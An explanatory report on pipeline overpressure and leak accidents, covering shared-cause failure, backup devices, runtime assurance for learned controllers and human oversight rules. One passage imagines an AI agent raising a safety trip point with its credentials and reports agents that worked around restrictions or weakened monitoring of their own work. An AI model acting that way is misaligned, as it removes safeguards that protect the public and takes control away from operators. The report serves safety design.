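With β at 5%, the first term is 5 in 10,000 and the second is about 0.9 in 10,000, for a total of about 6 in 10,000. The pair is six times as likely to fail as it would be if the failures were independent, and 85% of the risk comes from shared causes. If every failure is shared, the pair fails 1 time in 100, and the second device adds no protection.

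Adding a third device would lower the total from 6 in 10,000 to about 5 in 10,000, assuming that the same causes disable all three. It would almost eliminate the risk that the devices all fail independently, but would not change the risk that they fail from a shared cause. Using two devices that are each ten times more reliable would reduce the total about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if their failures were independent. Keeping the original two devices but cutting the proportion of failures that have a shared cause from 5% to 1% would bring the total down to 2 in 10,000.

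Estimating β is the hard part, because a company cannot determine it just by examining the equipment. At Winthrop Avenue, it also depended on what a crew was doing. For most of two years, the sensing lines could have failed together only in unusual ways, but then a single cut on a bypass pipe made them fail together.

The NTSB thought a failure modes and effects analysis would have found the problem. In this method, engineers list each part of a system, each way it can fail and what would follow. One row would have listed the failure as "main with sensing lines loses pressure" and the effect as "both regulators open". The method catches a failure only if somebody thinks to list it, but NiSource had already written down the essentials of this one in its 2015 notice to staff.

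### Relief valves, slam-shut valves and separate safety systems

The monitor regulator is one of several devices that can limit pressure. To judge any of them, an engineer needs to know where it gets its measurement and what else it shares with the controller.

A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure underneath exceeds a set value. The valve then opens and vents gas to the air. It needs no power or signal, and it responds to the pressure in the pipe it sits on. A relief valve at Winthrop Avenue would have responded to the real overpressure if it had been on the outlet pipe, which carried all the station's gas, but not if it had been on the abandoned main.

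The relief valve also has to be big enough to vent the excess gas. In the earlier model of a gas district, the regulator is normally one-tenth open, so when fully open it admits ten times the gas that customers normally burn. Suppose the relief valve must hold the pressure at 24 inches of water column, twice normal. Customers' appliances then burn twice their usual amount, and the relief valve has to vent the other eight-tenths of the inflow, or eight times the district's normal consumption. That is a lot of flammable gas to release in a street. A relief valve also sits idle for years, so nobody may notice that it is out of service, as happened at Centralia, where somebody had shut it off.

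A slam-shut valve stops the gas instead of venting it. A latch holds the valve open. When the pressure goes beyond a trip point, the latch releases and a spring drives the valve closed. It stays closed until a technician resets it. The drawback is that customers lose their gas. Pilot lights go out, and the company has to visit each home before it restores the supply, or unburned gas may escape indoors.

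Slam-shut valves usually have a sensing line, so they can act on the same wrong measurement as the regulator. If the valve's line at Winthrop Avenue had run to the cast-iron main, a high-pressure trip would never have operated, because the pressure there was falling. Many slam-shut valves also trip on low pressure, and that trip would have closed the valve as the main emptied, though only after the regulators had opened wide. A backup that measures the same wrong pipe is therefore still useful if it closes on a low reading, where the regulator opens.

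The NTSB said that NiSource's precautions during the work could have included relief valves, temporary slam-shut valves, and people stationed at critical points to close valves by hand. NiSource later told the agency that it was installing automatic pressure-control equipment and remote monitoring on all its low-pressure systems, which numbered 732 at the time of the accident. In the Merrimack Valley, the company replaced the low-pressure district with a high-pressure one that has a regulator at every house, so a wrong reading at a station can no longer send excess pressure into thousands of homes.

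The simplest limit, which needs no measurement, is a smaller valve or a restriction in the pipe that caps the flow of gas even when the regulator is fully open. But the opening has to be large enough for the coldest evening of the year. If demand that evening is five times what it is on a September afternoon, a valve just large enough to meet it can push the pressure in September to five times the set point. For a district set at 12 inches of water column, that is 60 inches, or about 2.2 psi. Any fixed limit is loose under ordinary conditions because it has to allow for the most demanding ones.

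Refineries and chemical plants, where the dangers are more varied, commonly use separate safety systems. The international standard IEC 61511 sets out how to design them. Each safety function consists of a sensor, a device that processes the sensor's reading, and a valve or switch that acts on the result. The standard grades each function by how often it may fail when needed. At the lowest grade, it may fail between 1 time in 10 and 1 time in 100, and each higher grade is ten times stricter.

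Two of its provisions are directly relevant to the pipeline accidents. However good the ordinary control system is, a designer can credit it with reducing a risk by no more than a factor of ten. A designer also may not use one device for both control and safety if its failure would both create the danger and disable the protection, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The two sensing lines at Winthrop Avenue were separate devices, so someone reading that provision hastily would have approved them, but the analysis has to trace the measurement all the way back to the pipe.

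### The same limits in software

Suppose a gas company installs a learned controller to run a district. Its response to a new situation is hard to predict, but engineers can still put limits on it. Most of these limits have mechanical precursors.

The easiest limit is a bound on the set point. The learned controller can set any pressure between, say, 10 and 13 inches, and a few lines of ordinary code reject everything else. This protects customers from an unsafe set point but not from a wrong reading, because the regulator still opens until its sensing line shows the set pressure. The set points at Winthrop Avenue were sensible throughout the accident. To limit the harm from a bad measurement, the bound has to apply to the valve opening.

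A limit on how fast the valve can move gives people more time, and it doesn't use the pressure reading either. The time needed depends on how soon someone can respond. In the Merrimack Valley, SCADA recorded the first sudden rise at 3:57 pm, and a technician at the Winthrop Avenue station recognised the heavy flow of gas at 4:30, 33 minutes later. In the model district, the valve starts one-tenth open. If it can move by at most one percentage point a minute, it could be 43% open after 33 minutes, with the pressure heading for about 52 inches, more than four times normal. Keeping the pressure below 24 inches for that long would require a limit of about 0.3 points a minute. The valve would then need half an hour to double its opening when people start cooking dinner, and pressure would drop in the meantime.

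Fixed bounds are therefore either loose or a nuisance. A more flexible approach lets the learned controller operate freely in ordinary conditions and replaces it when danger is near. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a version called Simplex, which switches between a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify and a simple one that engineers have verified. Such arrangements are called runtime assurance because the assurance comes from watching the system while it runs, without requiring advance proof that the complex controller is correct.

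The difficulty is deciding when to switch. If the simple controller takes over only at the pressure limit, it is too late, because the valve takes time to close and gas keeps coming in. The calculation resembles a car's braking distance. Let the simple controller do nothing but close the valve at a steady speed *v*, starting from an opening *u*. In the model, gas raises the pressure at a rate *a* times the opening, so while the valve closes the pressure can rise by at most

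*au²/2v*

This ignores the gas that customers burn, which errs on the safe side. Suppose *a* is 120 inches a minute and the valve needs half a minute to close from fully open. The pressure could then rise 1.2 inches from an opening of one-fifth, 7.5 inches from one-half, and 30 inches from fully open. If the pressure must never exceed 24 inches, the simple controller has to take over at 22.8 inches when the valve is one-fifth open and at 16.5 inches when it is half open. It can never let the valve open fully, because a 30-inch rise would exceed the limit even from zero pressure.

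With those numbers, an engineer can guarantee the 24-inch limit without knowing how the learned controller works. This is why runtime assurance appeals to people who want to use learned programs in dangerous places. The US Air Force has used a similar idea on its F-16 fighters since 2014. A program predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored map of the terrain, and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot is about to fly into the ground.

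The guarantee holds only if the switch receives the true pressure. If it were connected to the sensing line at Winthrop Avenue, its reading would fall from 12 inches towards zero, as far from the limit as possible, and it would leave the learned controller in charge. Even if it did switch, the usual simple controller, which opens the valve when pressure is low, would open it too. The proof would remain valid, but only for the pressure in the abandoned main. A Simplex design with one shared sensor therefore has the same weakness as the worker and monitor regulators.

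The switch would have worked with its own, separately powered gauge on the customers' side, an arrangement much closer to the backup valve at Milpitas. Adding the gauge takes little effort compared with verifying software, and it matters more for this kind of accident.

### Limits that an AI agent can change

Anyone with the right access can also change a software limit, such as a bound on a valve opening, because it is a number in a file or in a device's memory. This hardly matters for a learned controller that only outputs valve positions, since it has no means of editing the file. But an AI agent carries out tasks of many steps on a computer, and a company might well give it passwords for that work that could also let it change the limit.

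Such an agent need not intend any harm. If an engineer asks it to stop a safety trip from interrupting the supply, raising the trip point is a quick way to do that. In October 2026, Anthropic (in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*) and OpenAI (as ABC News reported) both described agents that had worked around restrictions or weakened the monitoring of their own work.

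In 2017 intruders exploited the same weakness at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, using malicious software called Triton to reach its safety controllers. The controllers have a physical key switch that can block changes to their program, but someone had left it in the position that allows changes. The staff discovered the intruders because their mistakes caused the safety system to shut the plant down.

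Physical limits can be disabled too, as the closed relief valve at Centralia shows. But somebody has to go to a relief valve with a tool to disable it, and that disables only one valve. NiSource had 2,072 low-pressure regulator runs. If each had a software limit that took its value from a central computer, a single bad instruction could change every limit in seconds. A key switch is almost as secure as a spring, as long as nobody leaves it unlocked for convenience.

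Software limits are still useful because they can adapt to the season, which a spring cannot, and can record every time they act. A reasonable design puts a software limit inside a looser physical one. The physical limit can then be crude, because it only has to prevent the worst outcome.

### What US rules require

The federal rules in force at the time of the Merrimack Valley accident did not require a limit independent of the regulators' readings. Houses on low-pressure systems did not have to have their own protection, and a station with a worker regulator and a monitor regulator was enough to comply. In October 2019 the NTSB asked PHMSA to require protection "that cannot be defeated by a single operator error or equipment failure" (NTSB, 2019).

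In December 2020 Congress passed the Leonel Rondon Pipeline Safety Act, named after the 18-year-old who died in Lawrence. The act gave PHMSA a year to write rules requiring gas companies to assess their district regulator stations and upgrade them where necessary. A station that relies on a worker regulator and a monitor regulator would have to eliminate the common mode of failure or have a further backup, such as a device that shuts off the gas or vents it.

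PHMSA proposed its rule in 2023, well after that deadline. Besides the pressure monitoring described earlier, the proposal called for at least two methods of overpressure protection at new, replaced or relocated stations on low-pressure systems. Requiring two methods would change little by itself, since a monitor regulator counts as one of them and two devices can read pressure from the same main. A more important provision would make companies minimise the risk that any single event, including excavation damage or an operating mistake, affects more than one of the protective devices.

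Neither provision is in force yet. Until PHMSA's final rule takes effect, the federal code still allows a company to build a low-pressure station with two regulators and two sensing lines on one main, as at Winthrop Avenue.

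## The case for leaving the decision to a person

A limit protects against the dangers its designer thought of, and the work at Salem Street was not among them. Some people conclude that when readings are in doubt, a person rather than the equipment should make the final decision, because a person can use evidence that nobody planned to collect.

The Merrimack Valley accident is also the best support for this view. A technician at Winthrop Avenue heard gas rushing through the regulators and shut them off, which stopped the flow there. But this was about 33 minutes after the pressure began to rise, and houses were already on fire.

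### What the security agencies advise

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps US companies protect essential services, and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) has a similar role in Australia. In December 2025, the two agencies published guidance on using AI in operational technology. Operational technology is programmable equipment, such as a pipeline's SCADA system, that monitors or controls something physical. Seven other agencies from six countries helped write the guidance, and companies can choose whether to follow it.

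The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, usually a person who must approve an action before it happens. They are concerned about safety and about delays, since an AI system may be too slow for equipment with strict timing. They also warn that when AI acts directly, a problem can grow before operators notice it. If a company lets AI change how equipment is controlled, the agencies suggest building in points where a person steps in, prompted by a safety threshold, another sensor or a change in the state of the plant.

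Companies should also be able to switch any AI-run process back to ordinary automation or manual work, and should decide in advance how bad the AI's output must get before they do. Staff should learn to check that output against other evidence. The guidance gives vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and the human senses as examples.

The guidance's strictest warning is about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can invent plausible but false answers. It still lists recommendations to operators among the possible uses of AI. Models have improved since December 2025, and a warning based on their error rate may weaken as they improve further. The agencies' other main argument, that humans are ultimately responsible for safety whatever tools they use, does not depend on the error rate. It implies that somebody must be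 able to examine a decision and answer for it.

The role of a human in the loop is less clear at a gas regulator station like Winthrop Avenue. A regulator adjusts its valve continuously, so nobody could approve every movement. Even a learned controller that changed the settings at each of 14 stations only once a minute would need 20,160 approvals a day. A person could approve the set points instead, but that would protect against a wrong reading no better than limiting the set points would. The remaining option is for a person to watch the controller and stop it when something looks wrong, which helps only if they notice in time.

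Returning to ordinary automation is a good remedy when the AI is at fault, but if a reading is wrong, ordinary automation may act on the same reading. The fallback then has to be manual work or a controller that uses a different measurement.

### The duty of oversight in Europe

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will make human oversight of some AI systems a legal duty. It sets stricter rules for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* explains that critical infrastructure is one of the eight sensitive areas the Act covers. The 2024 text includes safety components used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, but does not mention oil.

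*Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal*, from Pinsent Masons, lists human oversight among the duties for high-risk AI. Under the EU AI Act, the maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The maker must also help them stay aware that people tend to trust automatic output too much.

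These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year delayed them. The new date for the sensitive areas is 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law firm VdA gives a date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI that is built into a product or serves as its safety component. A stand-alone program that monitors a gas network for dangerous pressures would probably come under the 2027 date, and a valve sold with a learned safety function might come under the 2028 one.

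It is uncertain whether the duty covers a learned controller that runs the network. The Act's preamble describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without, such as a system for monitoring water pressure. On that description, a program that only monitors the pressure needs human oversight, but one that sets the pressure may not, although it could do more harm. However, the Act's definition of a safety component also covers parts whose failure endangers health or safety, so a lawyer could argue that the controller needs oversight too.

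### The human response on 13 September 2018

The controllers in Columbus could only watch the pressures and telephone for help. The times below come from accounts by the NTSB and the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:57 pm | SCADA records a sudden rise in pressure |
| 4:04 | First high-pressure alarm, from South Lawrence |
| 4:05 | Second high-pressure alarm, from Andover |
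| 4:06 | The control-room operator telephones the on-call technician |
| 4:07 | An alarm shows that the pressure is changing rapidly |
| 4:08 | An alarm shows that the pressure has reached the system's permitted maximum |
| 4:11 | A resident makes the first emergency call |
| 4:16 | The on-call technician reports smoke and explosions in the distance |
| 4:30 | A technician at Winthrop Avenue hears the gas and isolates the regulators |
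| 7:24 | The company reports that it has closed the critical valves |
| 6:27 am | The company confirms that the whole system is shut off |

The alarms showed that the pressure was too high, but the technicians still had to find out which of the 14 stations was letting the gas in. The technician at Winthrop Avenue recognised from the sound that a large amount of gas was passing through the regulators. The noise began to fade after the technician turned down the set points and isolated the regulators. The gas itself made the noise, so the sound was accurate evidence even though the sensing lines were on the wrong main.

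Isolating the regulators was also the right response, because a closed shut-off valve stops the gas whatever the pressure reading. Turning down the set point closes a regulator only once the set point is below the reading, and the pressure in the abandoned main was probably close to zero by then.

A company could fit a microphone or a flow meter to detect the same thing, but somebody would have to think of it first. A person at the station can notice a sign that nobody thought to monitor, which is the best argument for having a person there.

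Still, the technician and his colleagues already knew about the alarms when he heard the sound, and they had set out to find and shut down any station that was feeding high-pressure gas into the district. The diagnosis had begun with the SCADA readings, and his judgement completed it. That judgement also drew on experience, as the two technicians based in the Lawrence area had more than 45 years between them. The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, so a company that automates its stations may have fewer people who would recognise that sound.

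Most of the delay was travel and searching. Of the 33 minutes between the recorded rise and the technician's discovery, 7 passed before the first alarm, 2 more before the telephone call, and 24 more before a technician reached the right station. According to the NTSB, the company sent three technicians to check the 14 stations. If they had split the stations evenly and visited them in random order, the right one would on average have been almost a technician's third stop, so 24 minutes was quick. But the first emergency call came only five minutes after the operator picked up the telephone.

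### What a person needs in order to override a controller

To override a controller, a person needs a signal that does not depend on the controller's measurement, enough time, a means to act, and permission to use it. In the Merrimack Valley, several people had some of these, but nobody had all four soon enough.

The operator in Columbus had an independent signal, because the SCADA points measured the pressure in pipes that were still supplying customers. The crew at Salem Street apparently had one too, because they were watching a gauge on the new plastic main. But the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities wrote that gauges on that main would have revealed the overpressure, which seems to imply that the main had no gauges. The department also found that the company staff monitoring the pressure were not qualified to recognise an abnormal condition. The NTSB ruled out the construction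 crew's training as a factor, so the two agencies may have meant different people.

In 2010, PG&E's control room staff could move the valves at Milpitas but could not rely on their screens. If a learned controller and the person supervising it get their information from the same transmitters, one fault can mislead both.

Alarms also have to be rare enough for operators to take them seriously. Suppose a program checks each of 14 stations once an hour and raises a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks, or about 123 times a year. If a real overpressure happens once in 20 years, operators would see about 2,450 false alarms for each real one. The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC tells companies to make this comparison before relying on an AI system's alarms, and warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

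How long a person has to act depends on the pipeline. In the Merrimack Valley, 14 minutes passed between the recorded rise in pressure and the first emergency call. An alarm at 3:57 would have saved seven minutes, but the technician would still have arrived at about 4:23, after the fires began. Better training or a clearer screen in Columbus could have saved at most the two minutes before the call. Only someone already at the station, or able to close its valves remotely, could have acted before the first emergency call.

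With remote valves, the operator in Columbus could have acted at 4:06, but would have had to choose between finding the faulty station first and closing all 14. Closing them all would have been the right choice that afternoon, but a hard one, because it would have cut off thousands of homes on the evidence of two alarms, and a mistake would have meant relighting every pilot light in the district.

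The Salem Street crew could no longer respond once they had cut the bypass between the two mains, whereas the El Paso crew could still reopen the stopple. As a simple precaution, a crew that closes the valves on a bypass could watch the gauge before cutting the pipe, and reopen the valves if the pressure changes. They would have to wait long enough for the old main to lose pressure, which could take some time if the main is tight.

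Manually operated equipment can also fail. The company believed it had isolated the district at 7:24 pm, but a gauge in Lawrence still showed gas at 10:18. According to the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities, the main cause was a partly open critical valve at another station, on Massachusetts Avenue. A crew closed it at 6:26 the next morning, more than 14 hours after the accident began. The department concluded that the company had not maintained its critical valves.

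The technicians already had permission to shut down any station that was overfeeding the district, and this worked well. Shutting down the whole system took longer. The manager who led the company's field response reached the work site at 5:08, with a police escort through the traffic. After finding high pressure at a nearby house, he recommended a shutdown to his supervisor, then had to ask the engineering department which valves to close. Closing them took until 7:24, about two hours after his recommendation.

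PHMSA proposed in 2023 to require gas companies' procedures to state who may do what when a sign of overpressure appears, and in what order workers should reduce the pressure or shut off parts of the system. This would apply to control-room staff who receive an alarm and to construction workers who see a fire or a damaged sensing line.

### Standing by at the station

A technician waiting at Winthrop Avenue would have had all four things a person needs. Accounts conflict on whether Columbia Gas once posted people there. The NTSB reported in November 2018 that until about four years earlier, the company had required a technician to watch the pressure during any work that involved depressurising a main. The technician would have a gauge and direct contact with the crew, and could act quickly if something went wrong. The agency added that the company had not explained why it ended the practice.

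The NTSB was more cautious in its final report in 2019. It attributed the account to one current and one former employee, who had described technicians helping with such work at least five years earlier, and said it had found no supporting documents. NiSource denied that the policy or practice had ever existed. The company said it had spoken to 18 field and supervisory employees, including those the investigators had interviewed, and it provided sworn statements from all of them.

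The dispute matters more for judging the company than for judging the idea. NiSource did have a written rule that required technicians to stand by during excavation within 25 feet of a regulator station if the digging might damage a sensing line. The crew at Salem Street was more than 2,000 feet away, so the rule did not apply. In 2018 the NTSB recommended that NiSource monitor pressures during work on gas mains and place people or equipment at critical locations, ready to shut the system down immediately.

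PHMSA has proposed a similar requirement for all US gas distribution companies. Before construction work, a company would have to consider whether the work could cause an overpressure at a regulator station. If so, at least one qualified person would have to be present to monitor the pressure and shut off the gas. The company would have to give that person the locations of the critical valves, the pressure control records, and the authority to stop the work, unless its own procedures prohibit this.

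PHMSA estimated that requiring someone to stand by would cost $34.8 million a year, nearly a third of the cost of the whole rule. It put the cost of the Merrimack Valley accident at about $1.7 billion. At those figures, the requirement would pay for itself if it prevented one such accident every 49 years.

In May 2026 PHMSA's advisory committee supported this part of the proposal as written. But EnergyWorldNet's *The Distribution Rule Advances* (2026) reports that PHMSA was considering dropping the authority to stop work. Without that authority, the person on site could shut off the gas after a bad cut but might have no power to prevent it, even if the drawings showed sensing lines on the old main.

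The proposal also has an exemption that fits poorly with the case for human judgement. A company would not need anyone on site if it could monitor the pressure remotely and shut off the gas remotely or automatically. PHMSA therefore treats the person as a substitute for missing equipment. That is reasonable for an overpressure, which a gauge can detect and a valve can stop. But the exemption gives up the advantage the technician had at Winthrop Avenue, where he could notice something that no gauge was there to measure.

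Having all four things needed for an override does not guarantee a good decision. Enbridge's staff had them in 2010 and still restarted the ruptured line twice.

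## The case for automatic shutdown when signals conflict

The Enbridge staff who restarted a ruptured oil pipeline near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010 had correct alarms, remote control of the pumps, many hours to act and full permission to stop. They spent much of that time finding reasons to believe the alarms were wrong. Some people therefore argue that equipment should shut a pipeline down automatically if signals conflict and nobody resolves the conflict within a fixed time. The line should then stay down until somebody has evidence that the pipe is intact.

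The argument for automatic shutdown rests on how people explain alarms. Most leak alarms have a harmless cause, so experienced staff learn to look for one first, and they usually find one that fits. When a leak is real, the same habit leads them to attribute the alarm to a harmless cause.

Nuclear power stations already work on this principle. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when enough of its independent measuring channels, typically two out of four, pass a limit, without waiting for staff to agree. British practice also avoids relying on human action in the first 30 minutes of a fault. In the pipeline industry, calls for automatic shutdown usually concern valves. The Pipeline Safety Trust, a US advocacy group, has pressed for automatic or remote-controlled valves on existing pipelines. In 2015, after an oil pipeline burst near Refugio State Beach, California passed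 a law requiring pipelines near sensitive coastal waters to use the best available technology, such as automatic shutoff systems.

### Seventeen hours at Marshall

The Marshall pipeline, Line 6B, ran 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. To fit its delivery schedule, Enbridge planned to stop the line for ten hours from the evening of Sunday 25 July 2010. At 5:55 pm the control-room operator in Edmonton began switching off the pumps in order from upstream to downstream. He also raised the pressure held by a downstream valve at Stockbridge from 50 to 200 psig. About 45 seconds later, at 5:58, the pipe burst 0.6 miles beyond the Marshall pump station. The split was nearly 7 feet long and more than 5 inches across at its widest.

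The Marshall station shut down automatically, and three alarms appeared on the operator's screen almost at once. In the same few seconds, he stopped the station himself because it was next in the planned sequence. He later told the NTSB that he had not recognised a rupture. By 6:03 he had received a five-minute leak alarm, which signals the largest leaks, and seven more pressure alarms.

The Enbridge analyst on duty to interpret the leak software phoned at 6:05 to say that column separation near Marshall had caused the leak alarm. The alarm cleared within minutes, as leak alarms do once the oil stops moving. The operator then stopped worrying about the low pressure at Marshall, which stayed at zero all night.

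A new shift took over at about 8 pm. The new operator and one of the new shift leads later said that nobody had told them about the alarms. At 9:25 pm a resident called emergency services about a very strong smell of gas or crude oil near Marshall's airport. Firefighters searched the area with gas detectors, found nothing, and left before 11 pm. Over the 14 hours after the first call, dispatchers received seven more calls about similar smells. They told the callers that the fire department had already investigated, and did not contact Enbridge.

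At 4:04 am the operator started the line. Eight minutes later a five-minute leak alarm appeared, which the analyst now on duty again attributed to column separation. By 4:24 a twenty-minute leak alarm had also appeared, and the pressure just beyond Marshall was still below 1 psig. The shift lead and the analyst told the operator to keep pumping, and he started a larger pump. When the operator at the Sarnia terminal remarked on how slow the start was, the line's operator answered that either the line had drained badly or "I'm leaking".

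The operator stopped the pumps at 5:03. He had been pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour into the line, but the Sarnia terminal had received only 71,062 gallons in 59 minutes, so about 82% of the oil was missing. Enbridge's procedure for volume differences required staff to treat anything over 10% as a confirmed leak.

At 6:35 the shift lead called the supervisor on duty, and the analyst joined them. The supervisor thought they could either call it a leak or call it column separation and try again. The analyst called the alarm "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation, and the supervisor decided to try again. The Sarnia operator could hardly believe the decision. He told investigators that he had raised the possibility of a leak with both shift leads and the analyst, and that the analyst had dismissed it.

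The second start, at 7:20, went the same way. Leak alarms began at 7:36, and the pressure beyond Marshall never rose above 4 psig. The operator shut the line down at 7:52. He said "something about this feels wrong" and told Sarnia that it looked like a leak to him.

The next operator looked through the stored SCADA data, saw the sudden pressure drop from the evening before, and reported it. At 10:16 am, a shift lead asked the company's regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager didn't think so, reasoning that the weather was perfect and that somebody would have smelled a rupture and called. He was fine with the control room restarting the line.

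The staff had permission for a third start when, at 11:17, a gas company worker called to report oil running into a creek. By 11:18 the staff were closing remote valves on both sides of the break. The NTSB put the total release at 843,444 gallons and estimated that the two restarts had pumped 683,436 gallons of it, or 81%, into the broken pipe. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil. By July 2012 the cleanup had cost more than $767 million.

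### How the rupture discredited its own alarm

Several people in this account suspected a leak, and the instruments supported them. But the company's procedures led away from that conclusion, because the evidence of a rupture was also the evidence for ignoring the leak alarm. The steps were these:

1. The pipe burst, oil ran out, and part of the pipe emptied.
2. The leak software assumed a pipe full of liquid. It showed any void as column separation, whether vapour or a rupture had caused it.
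3. The software also found that less oil was coming out than going in, and raised a leak alarm.
4. Enbridge's flowchart told the analyst that the software was unreliable whenever it showed column separation. The analyst therefore discounted the alarm.
5. The cure for column separation is to pump in more oil. The staff did so, the oil ran out through the split, the void stayed, and the next alarm met the same answer.

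A larger rupture empties more of the pipe, so on this reasoning the worst leaks produce the best grounds for dismissing the alarm.

A second procedure had a similar flaw. When pressure failed to build along the line after a start, the operator had to check whether the line had held enough pressure while it was shut down. If it had, he was to treat the problem as a confirmed leak, and otherwise as column separation. But a pipe with a 7-foot split cannot hold pressure, so a rupture during the shutdown would lead him to treat a leak as column separation.

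The leak software also had a fault that night, unrelated to the rupture. After the shutdown, Enbridge staff closed the valves at the Niles pump station, upstream of Marshall, to accommodate an inspection tool travelling inside the line. The software took its Niles pressures from transmitters behind those valves, which no longer showed the pressure in the line. The same thing would happen to the sensing lines in the Merrimack Valley eight years later. Those Niles readings made the software show extra signs of column separation until the analyst corrected it, at about the time the first restart ended. The fault gave him a reason to distrust the software, but it did not explain the missing oil.

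Other evidence could have stopped this circular reasoning. The land between Marshall and the next station rises by at most 100 feet, so column separation was unlikely there. Leak alarms on Line 6B were also rare, according to alarm records. The NTSB found that the staff checked neither the terrain nor the alarm records before accepting the analyst's diagnosis.

### The ten-minute rule

Enbridge had made this mistake before. In March 1991, its 34-inch Line 3 burst at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and released 1.7 million gallons of oil, some of which reached a tributary of the Mississippi. Control-room staff in Edmonton blamed the alarms on column separation and instrument error, and kept pumping into the broken pipe for more than an hour.

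The company responded with a rule meant to prevent debate in the control room about whether to shut down. The rule required a shutdown if an operator saw abnormal pressure or flow for which "a reason cannot be established within a 10-minute period". The line then had to stay isolated until staff had verified or corrected the situation. Managers were confident that limiting pumping to ten minutes would keep any spill to a size they could handle.

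As worded, the rule stopped the line only when nobody had an explanation, so even a wrong explanation could keep it running. On the evening of the rupture, the analyst offered one about two minutes after the operator received the leak alarm. Any person or system that quickly produces plausible explanations, as an AI advisor could, makes a rule like this less likely to stop the line.

Enbridge had a stricter procedure for column separation itself. If the staff could not restore a full column within ten minutes, they had to shut the line down and close its valves. One operator said they had grown used to exceeding this limit. In May 2010 the company circulated a draft procedure that would have officially allowed this when staff knew about a column separation before starting the line. They would first estimate how long the pipe would take to refill, and the ten minutes would begin only after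 that time had passed. Staff had used the draft once, to start a line that the company had deliberately drained into storage tanks.

During the first restart on 26 July, a colleague pointed the shift lead to the draft. The shift lead estimated that refilling would take about 20 minutes, which would have allowed 30 minutes in all, but the pumps ran for 59. The draft was sensible for a line drained on purpose, because the company then knew how much oil was missing and where it had gone. At Marshall the shift lead had to guess how much had drained away, and any oil lost through a rupture made his estimate look too low.

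Afterwards Enbridge reaffirmed the ten-minute limit and barred operators and supervisors from overriding approved procedures. It also told its analysts to report only whether an alarm was valid, without proposing a cause.

### What an automatic stop would have changed

Supporters of automatic shutdown point out that Enbridge already had a written rule that a simple program could have applied. The company listed "leak triggers", such as a sudden fall in pressure, a pump station shutting itself down as the pressure drops, and an active leak alarm. If three or more occurred, the rule required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to field staff. All three of these triggers appeared within about five minutes of the rupture.

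However, a program that only stopped the pumps would have achieved almost nothing that evening, because the Marshall station stopped automatically and the operator was already shutting down the rest of the line. An automatic stop could not have prevented much of the 19% of the spill, about 160,000 gallons, that the restarts didn't cause. The other 81% escaped because someone was able to start the pumps again.

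The useful device would therefore have been a lock on restarting. Like the latch on a slam-shut valve, it would have kept the line shut down until someone reset it, and the reset would have required evidence from outside the control room. That evidence was not hard to get. Within 24 minutes of the gas worker's call, an employee from Enbridge's maintenance shop in Marshall confirmed that there was oil on the ground. A search at night without the caller's directions would have taken longer, but the line was already due to stand idle for ten hours.

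A lock would remove the temptation to explain an alarm away during an incident, but it would still apply any bad explanation that its designers had accepted beforehand. If programmers had copied Enbridge's flowchart into it, the lock would have released as soon as the software showed column separation, and no one would have been there to say that it felt wrong.

### San Pedro Bay and Main Pass

Similar accidents have happened twice since Marshall, under different owners. In January 2021 two container ships dragged their anchors across an oil pipeline in San Pedro Bay, California. The damaged pipe cracked slowly and began to leak on 1 October. The NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) describes how staff at the pipeline company, Beta Offshore, responded to eight leak alarms by shutting down and restarting the line seven times before shutting it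 down an eighth and final time.

They had three reasons to think the alarms were false. A tank that separates water from oil had malfunctioned that day, and the mixture in the pipe was about 50% water instead of the normal 0.5%. The link between the offshore platform and the shore kept dropping out, and the day-shift operator at first mistook the leak alarm for another lost connection. The leak software placed the leak at mile 0, which was on the platform.

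The third reason was the most misleading. The 17-mile line had a pressure meter only at each end, so the software could locate a large leak fairly well but a small one poorly. Staff found no oil when they looked around the platform and grew more confident that nothing was leaking, but the pipe was leaking under the sea about 4.7 miles from shore.

The staff did look for other evidence. Starting at about 12:20 am, they spent two hours comparing the flow at both ends by hand and found that 16 to 20 barrels an hour were missing. They stopped the pump and sent a boat to inspect the route. Its crew had only a spotlight and flashlights, and at 5:10 am they reported seeing nothing. The operator restarted the pump a minute later. In daylight, the boat's crew found a slick a mile and a half long.

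The times in the NTSB's account add up to about seven hours of pumping in the 14 hours after the first alarm. PHMSA estimated that the pipe had lost about 34 barrels by five minutes after that alarm. The total spill was 588 barrels, or about 24,700 gallons, and the damage came to about $160 million. An instruction in bold red letters in Beta's own procedure required staff to shut the line down if they suspected a leak or the system indicated one.

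As at Marshall, people outside the company knew about the oil before the operator, Beta, did. A ship's crew reported a slick to the Coast Guard at 6:30 pm on 1 October, and a satellite image taken at 6:58 showed a possible one. The agencies did not yet know where the oil came from, and they did not tell Beta.

The San Pedro Bay line already had an automatic shutdown that would stop all the pumps in less than five seconds if it detected abnormally low pressure. The pumps kept running, so the leak was evidently too small to trigger it. Beta's pipeline superintendent restarted the leak software during the evening, and PHMSA found that he had an operator put it into a "sleep" mode that suppresses alarms. If the software had been able to stop the pumps, people this sure that it was wrong might have switched it off sooner.

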